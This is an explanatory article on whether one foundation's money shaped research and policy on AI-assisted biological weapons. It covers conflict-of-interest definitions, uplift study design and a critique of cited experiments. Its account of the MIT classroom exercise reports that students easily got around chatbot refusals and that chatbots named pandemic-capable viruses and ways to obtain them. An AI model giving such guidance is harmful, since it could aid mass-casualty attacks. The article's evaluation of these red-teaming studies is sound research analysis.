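# Funding and conflict-of-interest claims in research on AI and biological weapons

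## The funders, the groups they pay and what counts as a conflict of interest

The dispute over money in research on AI and biological weapons mainly concerns Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It paid for much of the early work warning that AI could help people make biological weapons, and it supported think tanks and fellowships that brought the warning to policymakers in Washington. Its main donor was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Journalists, biosecurity researchers, open-source advocates and politicians have alleged that this money influenced what researchers studied, how they framed their results and which policies followed. Open Philanthropy and the groups it funds deny this.

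### One couple's money

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, started the foundation Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna, in 2011, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Coefficient Giving*. Good Ventures partnered with GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and in 2014 the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project. The project became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy's staff investigate and recommend grants, and Good Ventures pays for most of them.

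When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and that it wanted to advise more donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion, including over $200 million from outside Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, so roughly four-fifths still came from the couple.

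The grantmaker has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare were early favourites. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some in the movement, the "longtermists", give priority to protecting future generations from catastrophe. Advanced AI is a leading concern for them, and engineered pandemics are a related one. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes future biological risks as "capable of derailing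 centuries of progress or even causing human extinction". The funder is open about this view, and held a similar view before anyone had run an experiment on chatbots and pathogens.

Coefficient Giving's staff choose causes by asking how many people a problem affects and how badly, how little money it already attracts, and how much good more money could do. They can check their answers about lead poisoning against blood tests, but they have no such check for bioterrorism. In fields like this, Coefficient Giving says it relies more on qualitative comparison and intermediate goals. This gives its programme officers a good deal of freedom to decide what biosecurity research is useful.

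### How much, and to whom

Funding has grown fast. The figures below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from the second half of 2026.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

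August 2026 alone accounted for $352 million of the AI money. The biosecurity fund's page lists a total of over $260 million across more than 140 grants since the programme began, five years before COVID-19. That total must be out of date, because the three years in the table add up to at least $245 million.

Neither row measures spending on AI and biological weapons together. Much of the biosecurity money goes to respirators, ultraviolet light that disinfects shared rooms, and sequencing that detects new pathogens, none of which depends on any claim about chatbots. Some of the relevant grants are listed under AI instead. Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* reproduces a March 2025 grant of $37,000 for a study of how a group of experts working together performs on a virology test for AI models. Quoting the whole biosecurity budget as spending on AI-bioweapons research overstates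 that spending, and the papers that started the argument date from years when the budget was far smaller.

Five recipients come up again and again in the dispute:

- SecureBio is a nonprofit that, as SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* puts it, builds tools to measure whether AI systems could contribute to global catastrophic biological risk, the risk of a biological event severe enough to do lasting damage to civilisation worldwide.
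- The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a university research centre that studies epidemics and biological threats and advises governments on them.
- RAND is a large think tank that does much of its work for the US government.
- Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a Washington think tank that opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy.
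- The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

### What a grant lets the funder decide

A contract gives the payer the most control because the payer specifies the product. Open Philanthropy, for example, once paid the company Synonym Bio $30,000 to produce and publish an economic analysis of making food by gas fermentation. A restricted project grant ties the money to one piece of work, often one that the researchers proposed. SecureBio received $340,000 on these terms for a project on early warning of new pathogens under a named leader, Jeff Kaufman. The funder can refuse the topic, but it would not normally design the study or write it up.

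General support funds an organisation as a whole and lets it set its own programme. Open Philanthropy's grant list includes $264,000 in general support for the MIT Media Lab. A discretionary gift lets the head of the organisation decide how to spend the money, usually within a broad field. RAND's 2023 grants of $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity worked this way, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The funder of a discretionary gift gives up its say over projects, so its influence comes mostly from having chosen the person who decides.

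Project grants and general support can be hard to tell apart in practice. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $1,420,937 over three years for "research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology", a phrase broad enough to cover most of what SecureBio does. A funder can also have influence without formal control. An organisation that depends on one funder's general support is free to choose what it studies, but its director knows that the same funder will decide whether to renew the grant.

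A funder can also act before it receives any applications. Coefficient Giving opened its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals by naming mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules) and viruses engineered with AI tools as possible sources of some of the biggest risks to humanity. Its staff encourage existing grantees to propose bigger plans and help create organisations they think are missing. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned in his letter for 2025 against a funder thinking it has all the answers and slotting grantees into its own vision, "almost like subcontractors".

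### Uplift, and why it needs a control group

Much of the scientific dispute is about uplift studies. Uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to carry out a harmful biological task. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, such as planning the steps for growing a virus. One group can use the AI model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Graders score the work without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

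The result means very little without the control group. If 12 of 40 volunteers produce a workable plan with a chatbot's help and 10 of another 40 do so with a search engine, the uplift is five percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The choice of comparison also matters, because almost any chatbot will look powerful if the control group has no internet access. A finding about novices may not apply to trained biologists.

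SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test puts questions directly to a model and compares its answers with those of expert virologists. Tests like this show much more about what the model knows than about what a person could do with it. Researchers in this field have to choose the task, the volunteers, the comparison and the threshold for concern, mostly without a settled standard, and their hopes or fears could influence each choice.

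### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the people who judge their products. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the US Institute of Medicine's 2009 report on the subject, defines it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. In research, the primary interest is the integrity of the findings. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate within limits.

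On this definition, a researcher can have a conflict of interest without being influenced by it, so two common arguments fail. A researcher cannot rule out a conflict by saying that no funder changed a word of the paper, and a critic cannot show that the paper is wrong just by pointing to a grant, though the grant is a reason to examine the paper more closely.

The 2009 report rejects the common distinction between real and apparent conflicts. Calling a conflict merely apparent implies that a real one begins only when someone's judgement is biased, and by then the problem has become something else, possibly scientific misconduct. A loose category of appearances also lets "predisposed reporters" (the report's phrase) build accusations on circumstances that look bad only to people who lack the facts. A more useful test is whether a tie would trouble an informed observer, as Moskovitz's stake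 in Anthropic would. He moved it to his charity in 2025, when it had reportedly grown to about $500 million, to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). A malaria researcher whose university happens to house a biosecurity centre that the foundation funds has no tie worth mentioning.

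Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee would judge this by how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship has been, how much discretion the person has, how far the harm from a bad judgement would spread and who would hold the person to account. By these criteria, a think tank that gets nearly all its money from one foundation has a more serious conflict than a university laboratory with many sponsors. A team inventing a new test of AI models has a more serious conflict than a team following a standard protocol, and the conflict is more serious still if the new test's results feed into federal rules.

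The medical framework still fits this case awkwardly, because a foundation earns nothing when a paper concludes that AI is dangerous, whereas a drug company profits when a trial of its drug succeeds. Some critics cite the Anthropic investment as a financial motive, arguing that strict rules would protect large AI companies from smaller rivals. Mike Levine, then a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that it was misguided to think the funder, its donors or its grantees acted for financial gain. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the funder promised to donate any shares it receives from investments in AI and biosecurity companies, to keep its policy work "credibly independent". Most of the researchers on its grants have no known stake in Anthropic, but they plainly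 have a secondary interest in getting the next grant.

Other critics are concerned less with profit than with belief, and say that effective altruists were sure of the catastrophe before the studies began. Whether a conviction can be a conflict of interest depends on the definition. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* counts ideological interests alongside financial ones. The 2009 committee concentrated on financial interests because they are easier to measure and regulate, and did not claim that they corrupt more than other interests do.

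If convictions count as conflicts of interest, every scientist has one, including those who think the danger is overblown, and the term no longer distinguishes some researchers from others. Companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, have convictions too, along with money at stake. It seems better to keep the term for money, jobs and family ties, and to address conviction with methods that could have proved the researcher wrong, such as a control group.

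### Selection and influence

Suppose a foundation believes a bridge is about to collapse. Ten engineers have inspected it, and five agree. The foundation pays those five to write reports, and all five reports call the bridge unsafe. None of the engineers changed their minds. The reports match the foundation's view because it paid people who already agreed with it, which is called a selection effect.

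Now suppose the foundation pays five engineers who have no prior view, and they notice that it renews the contracts of colleagues who warn of danger. All five again report that the bridge is unsafe. This time there is an influence effect, because the money, or the hope of more, changed what the engineers found or said.

The town council receives five gloomy reports in both cases. Each report deserves less trust than it seems to if funding influenced its conclusions. If the funder instead selected engineers who were already worried, each may be honest and may well be right, but the council hears from the five worried engineers who have funding and hardly at all from the five who trust the bridge. In its critical article on CSET, the Washington Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them, but adds that some critics think this still gives the preferences of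 the wealthy more weight in policy.

The best evidence for telling the effects apart is a dated record of what people thought before they were funded. An engineer who called the bridge unsafe in print two years before the first grant did not get that opinion from the grant. If an engineer's opinion changes after the grant, that suggests influence, and the evidence is stronger if similar engineers whom the foundation turned down did not change their minds. Drafts, letters and grant terms might show that a funder asked for changes. Publishing results that disappointed the funder would be evidence against influence, as would the same result from a team with a different funder. Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. For example, rejected applicants differ from successful ones, and researchers who hope for a grant may start to adjust their views long before applying, which makes the earlier record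 less reliable.

### The charges since 2019

Only the accusations made in April 2019 and November 2023 are mainly about biology. The others are about general AI policy, but they are relevant to biosecurity because the same funder, and often the same think tank, is active in both fields.

- April 2019: Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that large philanthropic gifts could turn her field towards the wrong risks.
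- October 2023: Politico reported charges that Open Philanthropy's network was steering Congress towards remote AI dangers, to the possible benefit of leading AI companies.
- November 2023: a pseudonymous essay, *Propaganda or Science*, argued that papers from groups with Open Philanthropy money overstated the biological danger of open-weight models.
- December 2023: Politico tied RAND, which had taken over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, to the drafting of President Biden's executive order on AI.
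- 2024: Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows on loan to the government might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders.
- April 2026: the Washington Examiner charged, from documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that a CSET researcher on loan to the Biden White House had advanced policies that Anthropic supported.
- 4 September 2026: Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the market value of AI companies.
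- 15 September 2026: Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, relayed critics' claims of a coordinated campaign with Moskovitz's money behind it.
- 15 September 2026: Scribner reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, placed groups with links to effective altruism in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation.
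- 17 September 2026: Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, charged that organisations warning the public about AI had Anthropic's allies as backers.

The critics describe several ways funding may influence research and policy. A dominant funder may determine which dangers researchers study. Authors who hope for another grant may overstate a result, and experimenters may choose tests that suit their funder. Discretionary gifts may give a think tank more influence while it advises on an executive order, and philanthropies may place sympathetic staff in government by paying their salaries. Investments and family ties may give the funder a stake in the resulting rules. Another possible source of influence, unrelated to Moskovitz or Tuna, is that AI companies pay some of the groups that test their models for biological risk.

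## Whether one foundation set the agenda of biosecurity research

In April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, Filippa Lentzos published "Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The article was about Open Philanthropy's grants for biology, not AI. But Open Philanthropy was already funding some of the groups that would later work on AI and biological weapons. If its money changed what those groups thought important, the change began before any of them had tested a chatbot.

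### Lentzos's argument

Biosecurity covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, reckless research, and deliberate attacks by states or terrorists. Lentzos pointed out that these differ greatly in likelihood and that global catastrophes are among the least likely. Open Philanthropy cared most about those catastrophes and was making large grants to a few carefully chosen organisations. Lentzos wrote that the grants were "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity", which left less of it to study more likely dangers.

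Lentzos also objected to the funder's lack of accountability. Voters can, in principle, remove a government that sets bad priorities, but they have no such power over a foundation. Open Philanthropy was becoming powerful in international biosecurity policy, which states had mostly handled, faster than academics could study its effects. She feared that heavy spending on one kind of risk might irreversibly change the field's thinking before anyone had checked whether the change was good.

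Her view of the risks predated her complaint about the money. In 2014 she had argued that synthetic biology is harder than people suppose, that even experts struggle to make a pathogen more dangerous, and that terrorists have little interest in biological weapons of mass destruction. In 2017 she criticised Bill Gates for drawing attention to bioterrorists when states were the more serious concern. That criticism applies less well to Open Philanthropy than to Gates. *Open Philanthropy Project Biosecurity Update (2018)*, a talk by one of the funder's programme officers (Zabel, 2018), listed risks from states among the areas where newcomers might do the most good.

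### How unlikely is too unlikely

People who share Open Philanthropy's priorities mostly accept that the worst catastrophes are improbable. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) argues that preventing them can be a better use of money than reducing smaller risks, even on conservative estimates, because human extinction would also keep all future generations from existing.

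If the chance that an engineered pathogen kills everyone this year is one in a million, the expected toll among the roughly 8 billion people alive is 8,000 deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight. Nobody has data that could distinguish these two probabilities. Lentzos's "extremely unlikely" therefore does not defeat the argument for spending, but that argument depends on a probability nobody can measure. People who give great weight to future generations will accept the funder's conclusion at a far lower probability than people who do not, so their disagreement can be explained without reference to funding.

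Effective altruists who discussed Lentzos's article online had other objections. One of them, a professional adviser to philanthropists who admitted to the bias, thought Lentzos was treating the field as zero-sum when she could have asked Open Philanthropy to fund ordinary biosecurity as well. The adviser also found it inconsistent to describe researchers as both valuable experts and easily swayed by a rich donor, and suggested that the donor's reasons may have persuaded them. The adviser added that governments also steer research and seldom plan beyond the next election.

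The point about persuasion is weak, because even a very good scientist with salaries to pay has to study something that someone will fund. The point about governments is better, since American biosecurity had already gone through a similar upheaval when the US government turned its attention to bioterrorism after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

Some of the discussion supported Lentzos. The person who started it had talked to biosecurity researchers and become convinced that a single funder could strongly influence a field. The researchers were excited about the money but wary of how suddenly it had changed which projects were easy to fund. Some established people had moved to catastrophic risks, which some felt were a valid concern but should not overwhelm everything else. One suggestion was that Open Philanthropy pay for an outside study of its own effects, and another was to survey leading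 people in the field on whether the change had been for the better. Such a survey, with names withheld, would have been much better evidence than the testimony that came out four years later.

### Nancy Connell and the anonymous researchers

In a late 2023 Politico article on effective altruists in Washington, Nancy Connell, a microbiologist who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said her superiors there had pressed staff to frame their work as catastrophic to win grants. Other biosecurity researchers criticised Open Philanthropy's influence anonymously, for fear of losing funding. The Center denied Connell's account. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, also responded.

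Connell made the allegation under her own name and about her own workplace, so it deserves some weight. She alleged that people came under pressure to change how they described their work, which goes beyond a funder choosing people who already described it that way. But this is one person's recollection, and her former employer denies it. "Framing" could also mean adding a paragraph about worst cases to a proposal on hospital preparedness, which is the kind of tailoring applicants do for every funder, or misleading officials by telling them that a remote danger is close. Grant proposals and internal emails from before and after the first grant would show whether either happened at the Center.

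The anonymous accounts are harder to use because readers cannot tell whether these researchers saw the events themselves, whether Open Philanthropy had turned down their applications, or whether several of them were repeating the same story. Their fear is believable, though it does not prove that the funder has ever punished a critic. They had few other sources of funding, and in 2019 the person who started the online discussion of Lentzos's article showed similar caution, declining to give details of the conversations with researchers so that people could go on speaking freely. That person was an effective altruist, with no obvious reason to make the funder look intimidating. If researchers do keep quiet, there is more criticism than has been published, but nobody knows how much more.

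People who work on catastrophic biology avoid publishing details that could help an attacker. Zabel described withholding a document from a potential ally because one adviser objected, although she thought the danger was minimal. This caution makes sense for facts about pathogens, but it also stops outsiders from fully checking why Open Philanthropy ranks one threat above another. Some effective altruists have complained that newcomers to biosecurity defer to its staff without seeing their reasoning.

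### What the grants changed at Johns Hopkins

The Center was working on very large attacks long before Open Philanthropy existed. It opened in 1998, and in 2005 it ran Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack. In 2015 its director, Tom Inglesby, co-wrote a paper on bioterrorism and pathogens that could cause pandemics. In a study that year, the Center asked experts how likely a bioterrorist attack was and found that they disagreed considerably. Open Philanthropy first gave the Center money in October 2016.

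The funder wanted work on global catastrophic risks, a narrower subject than large attacks. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains a grant of $16 million over three years, made in January 2017. It says that the field had produced "little to no recent work" on these risks, and that the Center did not seem to rank them as highly as the funder did. But the Center was willing to take continuing advice and planned to devote about a third of its funding and staff time to these risks. The two organisations would choose priority projects together, though the grant was mostly unrestricted. Staff at the Center reviewed this account before publication. In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Open Philanthropy Project Awards $16 Million to Center for Health Security* (2017), the deputy director, Anita Cicero, called the two organisations' goals "a great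 match".

This is good evidence that the money influenced which subjects the Center studied. The Center's priorities differed somewhat from the funder's, yet it planned to give a third of its effort to the funder's main concern once the grant arrived. This is not evidence that anyone exaggerated, but it makes Connell's account more plausible, because the Center's managers knew which kind of work the funder valued more than they did and would need to ask for more money in three years.

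Open Philanthropy expected the grant to raise the Center's annual budget from $5.3 million to about $8 million. The increase, roughly $2.7 million, is a third of the new budget. On these planned figures, the Center could take up catastrophic risks and still spend as much as before on ordinary preparedness, which supports the adviser's objection that the field need not be zero-sum. But about $1.5 million a year was to pay for existing staff to stop taking on projects they considered less important. Lentzos was complaining more about experts' attention than about dollars, and the grant redirected that attention as she said such grants would, although the staff may well have been glad to drop those projects.

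Open Philanthropy also argued that its money would make the Center more independent. The Center had relied heavily on government grants and contracts, which took up its leaders' time and, in the funder's view, discouraged frank advice. That is plausible, since contractors are often reluctant to criticise the agency that pays them. But $16 million over three years is about $5.3 million a year, or two-thirds of the enlarged budget, so the Center became more dependent on one foundation even as it became freer to criticise the government.

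In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave it another $20.2 million over three years, partly for a programme that trains future leaders in biosecurity. The 2023 renewal was $10 million over three years, about half as much. Together the three grants come to $46 million, about a quarter of the $191 million that Open Philanthropy had given to biosecurity by February 2024. Lentzos was right that a few groups were getting very large grants.

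### New ideas and new people

The concept of a global catastrophic biological risk spread quickly after the 2017 grant. That August, the Center's journal, *Health Security*, published a set of articles on it. Scholars from the Center proposed a working definition. Jaime Yassif, the Open Philanthropy officer who had handled the grant, wrote one of the articles, and Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's paper on extinction appeared alongside it. Zabel took the many submissions as a sign that the field had become interested. Some authors may have found the idea convincing, and others may have been responding to Open Philanthropy's funding.

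Several of these people later moved between Open Philanthropy and the groups it funded. Snyder-Beattie joined Open Philanthropy, investigated the Center's 2019 grant and now runs the biosecurity fund. He had defended spending on extinction risks in print two years before that grant, so he is a clear case of selection. Yassif left Open Philanthropy for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction. NTI received $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy for work on catastrophic biological risks and hired her to run the projects. None of this is improper in a small field, but it means that the same few people wrote the case for a research area, decided which groups should get money for it and then spent some of that money.

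Open Philanthropy also selected people at the start of their careers, accepting six applicants in 2018 for a scheme that paid for graduate study and internships. Zabel said the purpose was to help people who were "relatively value aligned with our view on biosecurity" enter the field. Such a scheme can change a profession over twenty years by influencing who enters it, even if no researcher changes their mind. Zabel worried that students would read the funding as a strong endorsement of careers that her team did not yet understand well. She also thought it "very reasonable" for sceptics to fear that speculative dangers would distract from people suffering now.

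### A small share of biosecurity and most of one part of it

The funder looks more or less dominant depending on what its spending is compared with. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, an early review of the field, put US federal spending at nearly $6 billion in 2012 and described philanthropy's role as "quite limited". A rough estimate from early 2024, made in about 40 hours under contract to Open Philanthropy, put biosecurity philanthropy at around $1 billion a year. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation each accounted for more than $300 million of that, and Open Philanthropy for about $30 million, or roughly 3%.

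| Type of spending | Annual total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| US government biosecurity | about $24 billion | 0.1% |
| All biosecurity philanthropy | about $1 billion | 3% |
| Philanthropy by the main funders of work on global catastrophic biological risks | about $43 million | 70% |

The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the last row depends partly on how the money was classified. The estimate counted all money from funders close to effective altruism as spending on catastrophic risks but put the big health foundations' spending in other categories, although a faster vaccine funded by the Gates Foundation would also help in a catastrophe.

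The first row is the wrong one for judging who sets the agenda, because most biosecurity money goes to vaccines, disease surveillance and laboratory research. Much less pays people to decide which threats matter and to tell governments about them, so a modest grant has a large effect on that work. An extra $2.7 million a year was enough to increase by half the budget of what Open Philanthropy considered the leading American think tank in the field.

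Funding was most concentrated in work on AI and biology. The person who made the estimate struggled to find any project explicitly on the subject that had no money from effective altruists. That money usually came from Open Philanthropy. The search did not cover AI safety budgets, so it probably missed some projects. Even so, when the disputed papers on open-weight models appeared in 2023, a researcher seeking foundation money for a sceptical study of AI and bioweapons would have had very few foundations to ask.

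This is partly because other donors withdrew. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and shares many of effective altruism's priorities, interviewed officials and experts in 2023 for a guide to biosecurity giving. It found that many traditional foundations had tired of pandemics after COVID-19, and that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had removed millions of dollars more. One former US policymaker said that without philanthropists this work was "not going to get funded". Founders Pledge wanted the guide to attract donors, so it had reason to stress the shortage. If the policymaker was right, though, much of the research on catastrophic risks would not have happened without Open Philanthropy, and the funder did not push other sponsors aside. Researchers would still depend on its future funding decisions.

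### Whether newer funders reduce the dependence

In September 2026 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to a team at the University of Virginia led by Stephen Turner. According to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, published that October, the team will recruit about 150 students in biology and related fields. It will randomly assign them to write or troubleshoot laboratory protocols with either a leading AI model or web search alone. The company Signature Science will score the protocols and try to carry them out in a laboratory, without knowing which group wrote them. All the experiments use harmless organisms and standard cell lines.

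Turner wants to know whether a model's benchmark scores predict what a person can do with its help. AI companies, governments and funders base decisions on those scores, and he says there is little research on the gap between scores and what people achieve. Because the study has a control group and blind grading, people who warn about chatbots cannot blame a hostile funder's choice of method if the students with AI do no better, and critics of Open Philanthropy cannot attribute the result to Moskovitz's money if those students do much better.

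The grant therefore does more for the evidence than its size suggests, but it does much less for the balance of funding. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments so far in 2026 are more than forty times as large. If other foundations still spend about what they did in the 2024 estimate, Coefficient Giving's share of all biosecurity philanthropy has risen from 3 per cent to about 13 per cent, although some of those commitments will cover several years. A grant to Virginia also does not help think tanks in Baltimore or Washington that would have to lay people off if Coefficient Giving did not renew their funding. They would need a second funder big enough to replace it.

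Governments are the most likely source of money on that scale. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the British government would put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit. The announcement gave no director, start date or period for spending the money. The lab's first tasks are to detect new biological threats early and speed up vaccines and treatments, so it may do little to test claims about chatbots and weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in computing credits, model access and technical support, so as much as two-thirds of the lab's announced resources would come from two AI companies.

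## Whether funded papers overstated the danger of openly released models

In 2023 several researchers with links to Open Philanthropy warned that releasing the weights (trained parameters) of powerful AI models could help people make biological weapons. The most detailed attack on their evidence came from a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, who published *Propaganda or Science* in early November on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about advanced AI. 1a3orn followed up every citation about biological risk in one policy paper, and concluded that, apart from statements by AI companies, the evidence rested on a single experiment with no control group, and that Open Philanthropy had funded many of the people and organisations in the chain of citations.

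The essay complains that the experiments were badly designed, that researchers claimed more than they had shown, and that the funder may have got the science it wanted. Researchers can design bad experiments without a funder's influence, so each complaint needs its own evidence.

### The evidence 1a3orn wanted

1a3orn wanted evidence of two things before anyone restricted open-weight models: that a chatbot gives people dangerous information they could not easily find in textbooks, videos or web searches, and that missing information is what stops people from making biological weapons. The main obstacle to making an atomic bomb, for example, is getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. If practical work accounts for 99.9% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a chatbot that provided all the necessary information would remove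 only 0.1% of the difficulty.

A control group with only web access would test the first point. Finding out whether information is the real obstacle is harder, because it also requires studying the practical work. 1a3orn cited a paper by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who argued that developing a weapon is a far bigger obstacle than learning how to make one.

1a3orn also asked policymakers to count the benefits of open models. The anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and 1a3orn wrote that even a hundred such attacks could be worth it if open-source AI sped up cures for several cancers. This is the weakest part of the essay, because the papers were mainly about viruses that could start a pandemic, and COVID-19 had just killed millions. When a critic raised this, 1a3orn answered correctly that at least one of the papers had used anthrax as an example, but five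 deaths is still not a sensible measure of the worst case.

### From a policy paper to a classroom

The policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), came from a team of 22 led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit. The team accepted that open release had so far done much more good than harm, but argued that some models likely to appear soon might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They recommended that developers assess the risks beforehand, including what someone could do by retraining the model, and consider alternatives such as giving access to selected researchers. They also recommended that governments enforce safety measures through liability law, licences or fines where the stakes were high enough.

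1a3orn described Seger and colleagues as arguing for a ban on powerful open-source models. Seger and colleagues were more cautious, writing that model sharing "remains a valuable practice in most cases". Still, if a government requires a licence for a model and refuses to grant it, that model's developer faces a ban.

Seger and colleagues did no biological experiments, so their warning about weapons depends on the work they cited, some of which came from AI companies. For example, they wrote that testers had found GPT-4 able to re-engineer "known harmful biochemical compounds". 1a3orn checked OpenAI's document and found only a statement that the model had re-engineered some compounds that were publicly available online. 1a3orn thought this suggested, if anything, that GPT-4 added little to what the internet already offered.

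Anthropic's evidence was more relevant. Its staff had worked with biosecurity experts for more than 150 hours and judged that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor more than internet access alone. 1a3orn had wanted this comparison and called Anthropic's evidence the best of the evidence cited. But Anthropic had published its conclusion without the data, so outsiders could not check it. Seger and colleagues themselves warned that companies might use safety concerns as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage. Anthropic had also said that the effect was "likely small today". Seger and colleagues quote this caveat in one place, but elsewhere they report "significant potential for biosecurity risks" without it.

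They cited two academic works for the claim that chatbots could reduce the expertise needed for dangerous biology. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes chatbots, which might help less skilled people, from specialised design tools, which might help experts create something worse than any natural pathogen. Sandbrink suggests that a chatbot could have corrected some of the mistakes that held back past weapons programmes. But the article is conceptual, with no experiment, and he calls the risks "still largely speculative". He also leaves open whether chatbots teach dangerous subjects any better than a search engine.

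Sandbrink's evidence of what novices could do with a chatbot came from the other work that Seger and colleagues cited, Soice, Rocha and colleagues' *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023). Both citations therefore lead to the same classroom exercise at MIT, though a reader could easily have thought that two teams had found the danger independently. 1a3orn found that a statement from Helena, a think tank, and a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, also cited the exercise.

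### An hour with chatbots at MIT

The exercise took place in a course called Safeguarding the Future. Students without a scientific background and some instructors formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate training in the sciences did not take part. Each group had an hour and one computer to get chatbots to guide them through choosing, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. They could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions and also use several other chatbots. The students could use search engines on their own devices as well.

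Soice and colleagues reported that the chatbots named four viruses and described in general terms how someone might obtain them. The chatbots occasionally refused to answer, but the groups that met refusals easily got around them. The researchers thought most of the advice matched what an expert would say, although the chatbots missed one important obstacle. The researchers judged that chatbots could not yet enable a novice to cause a pandemic. They attributed this more to the lack of publicly known viruses that would reliably cause one than to any weakness in the chatbots.

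"Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?" says in its abstract that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists have credibly identified some, even to people with little laboratory experience. The paper recommends that outside experts test any new model larger than GPT-3 before the public can use it, that developers remove the most dangerous publications from training data, and that companies screen all synthetic DNA. It estimates that those publications make up less than 1% of the biomedical literature. None of these proposals would forbid the release of a model's weights.

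An hour's work by about a dozen people cannot support such a broad prediction. The paper's methods section describes it as "a qualitative classroom exercise", without replicated prompts or detailed records, and the paper is based on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they probably knew better than most novices what to ask. Every group had both chatbots and search engines, so the exercise cannot show what the chatbots contributed. Giving one or two groups only search engines would have required no extra money or time, although the comparison would have been rough with so few people.

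The exercise does show that the safeguards on early 2023 chatbots were easy to get around, a finding that doesn't require a control group.

### Seventeen people and an uncensored Llama

1a3orn also reviewed a newer experiment to see whether research on the subject had improved. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) described it in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, and some of the same people at MIT and SecureBio ran it. Their paper came out after the policy paper and cites it, so the experiment is not part of the policy paper's evidence.

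The team recruited 17 people from the Boston area through professional networks. Some knew no biology and others were graduate students in synthetic biology, though none specialised in viruses. They had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus while pretending to be terrorists who openly stated their aims. The team chose this virus because its descendants still circulate and give people some immunity, and estimated a chance of about 95% that it would fail to spread today.

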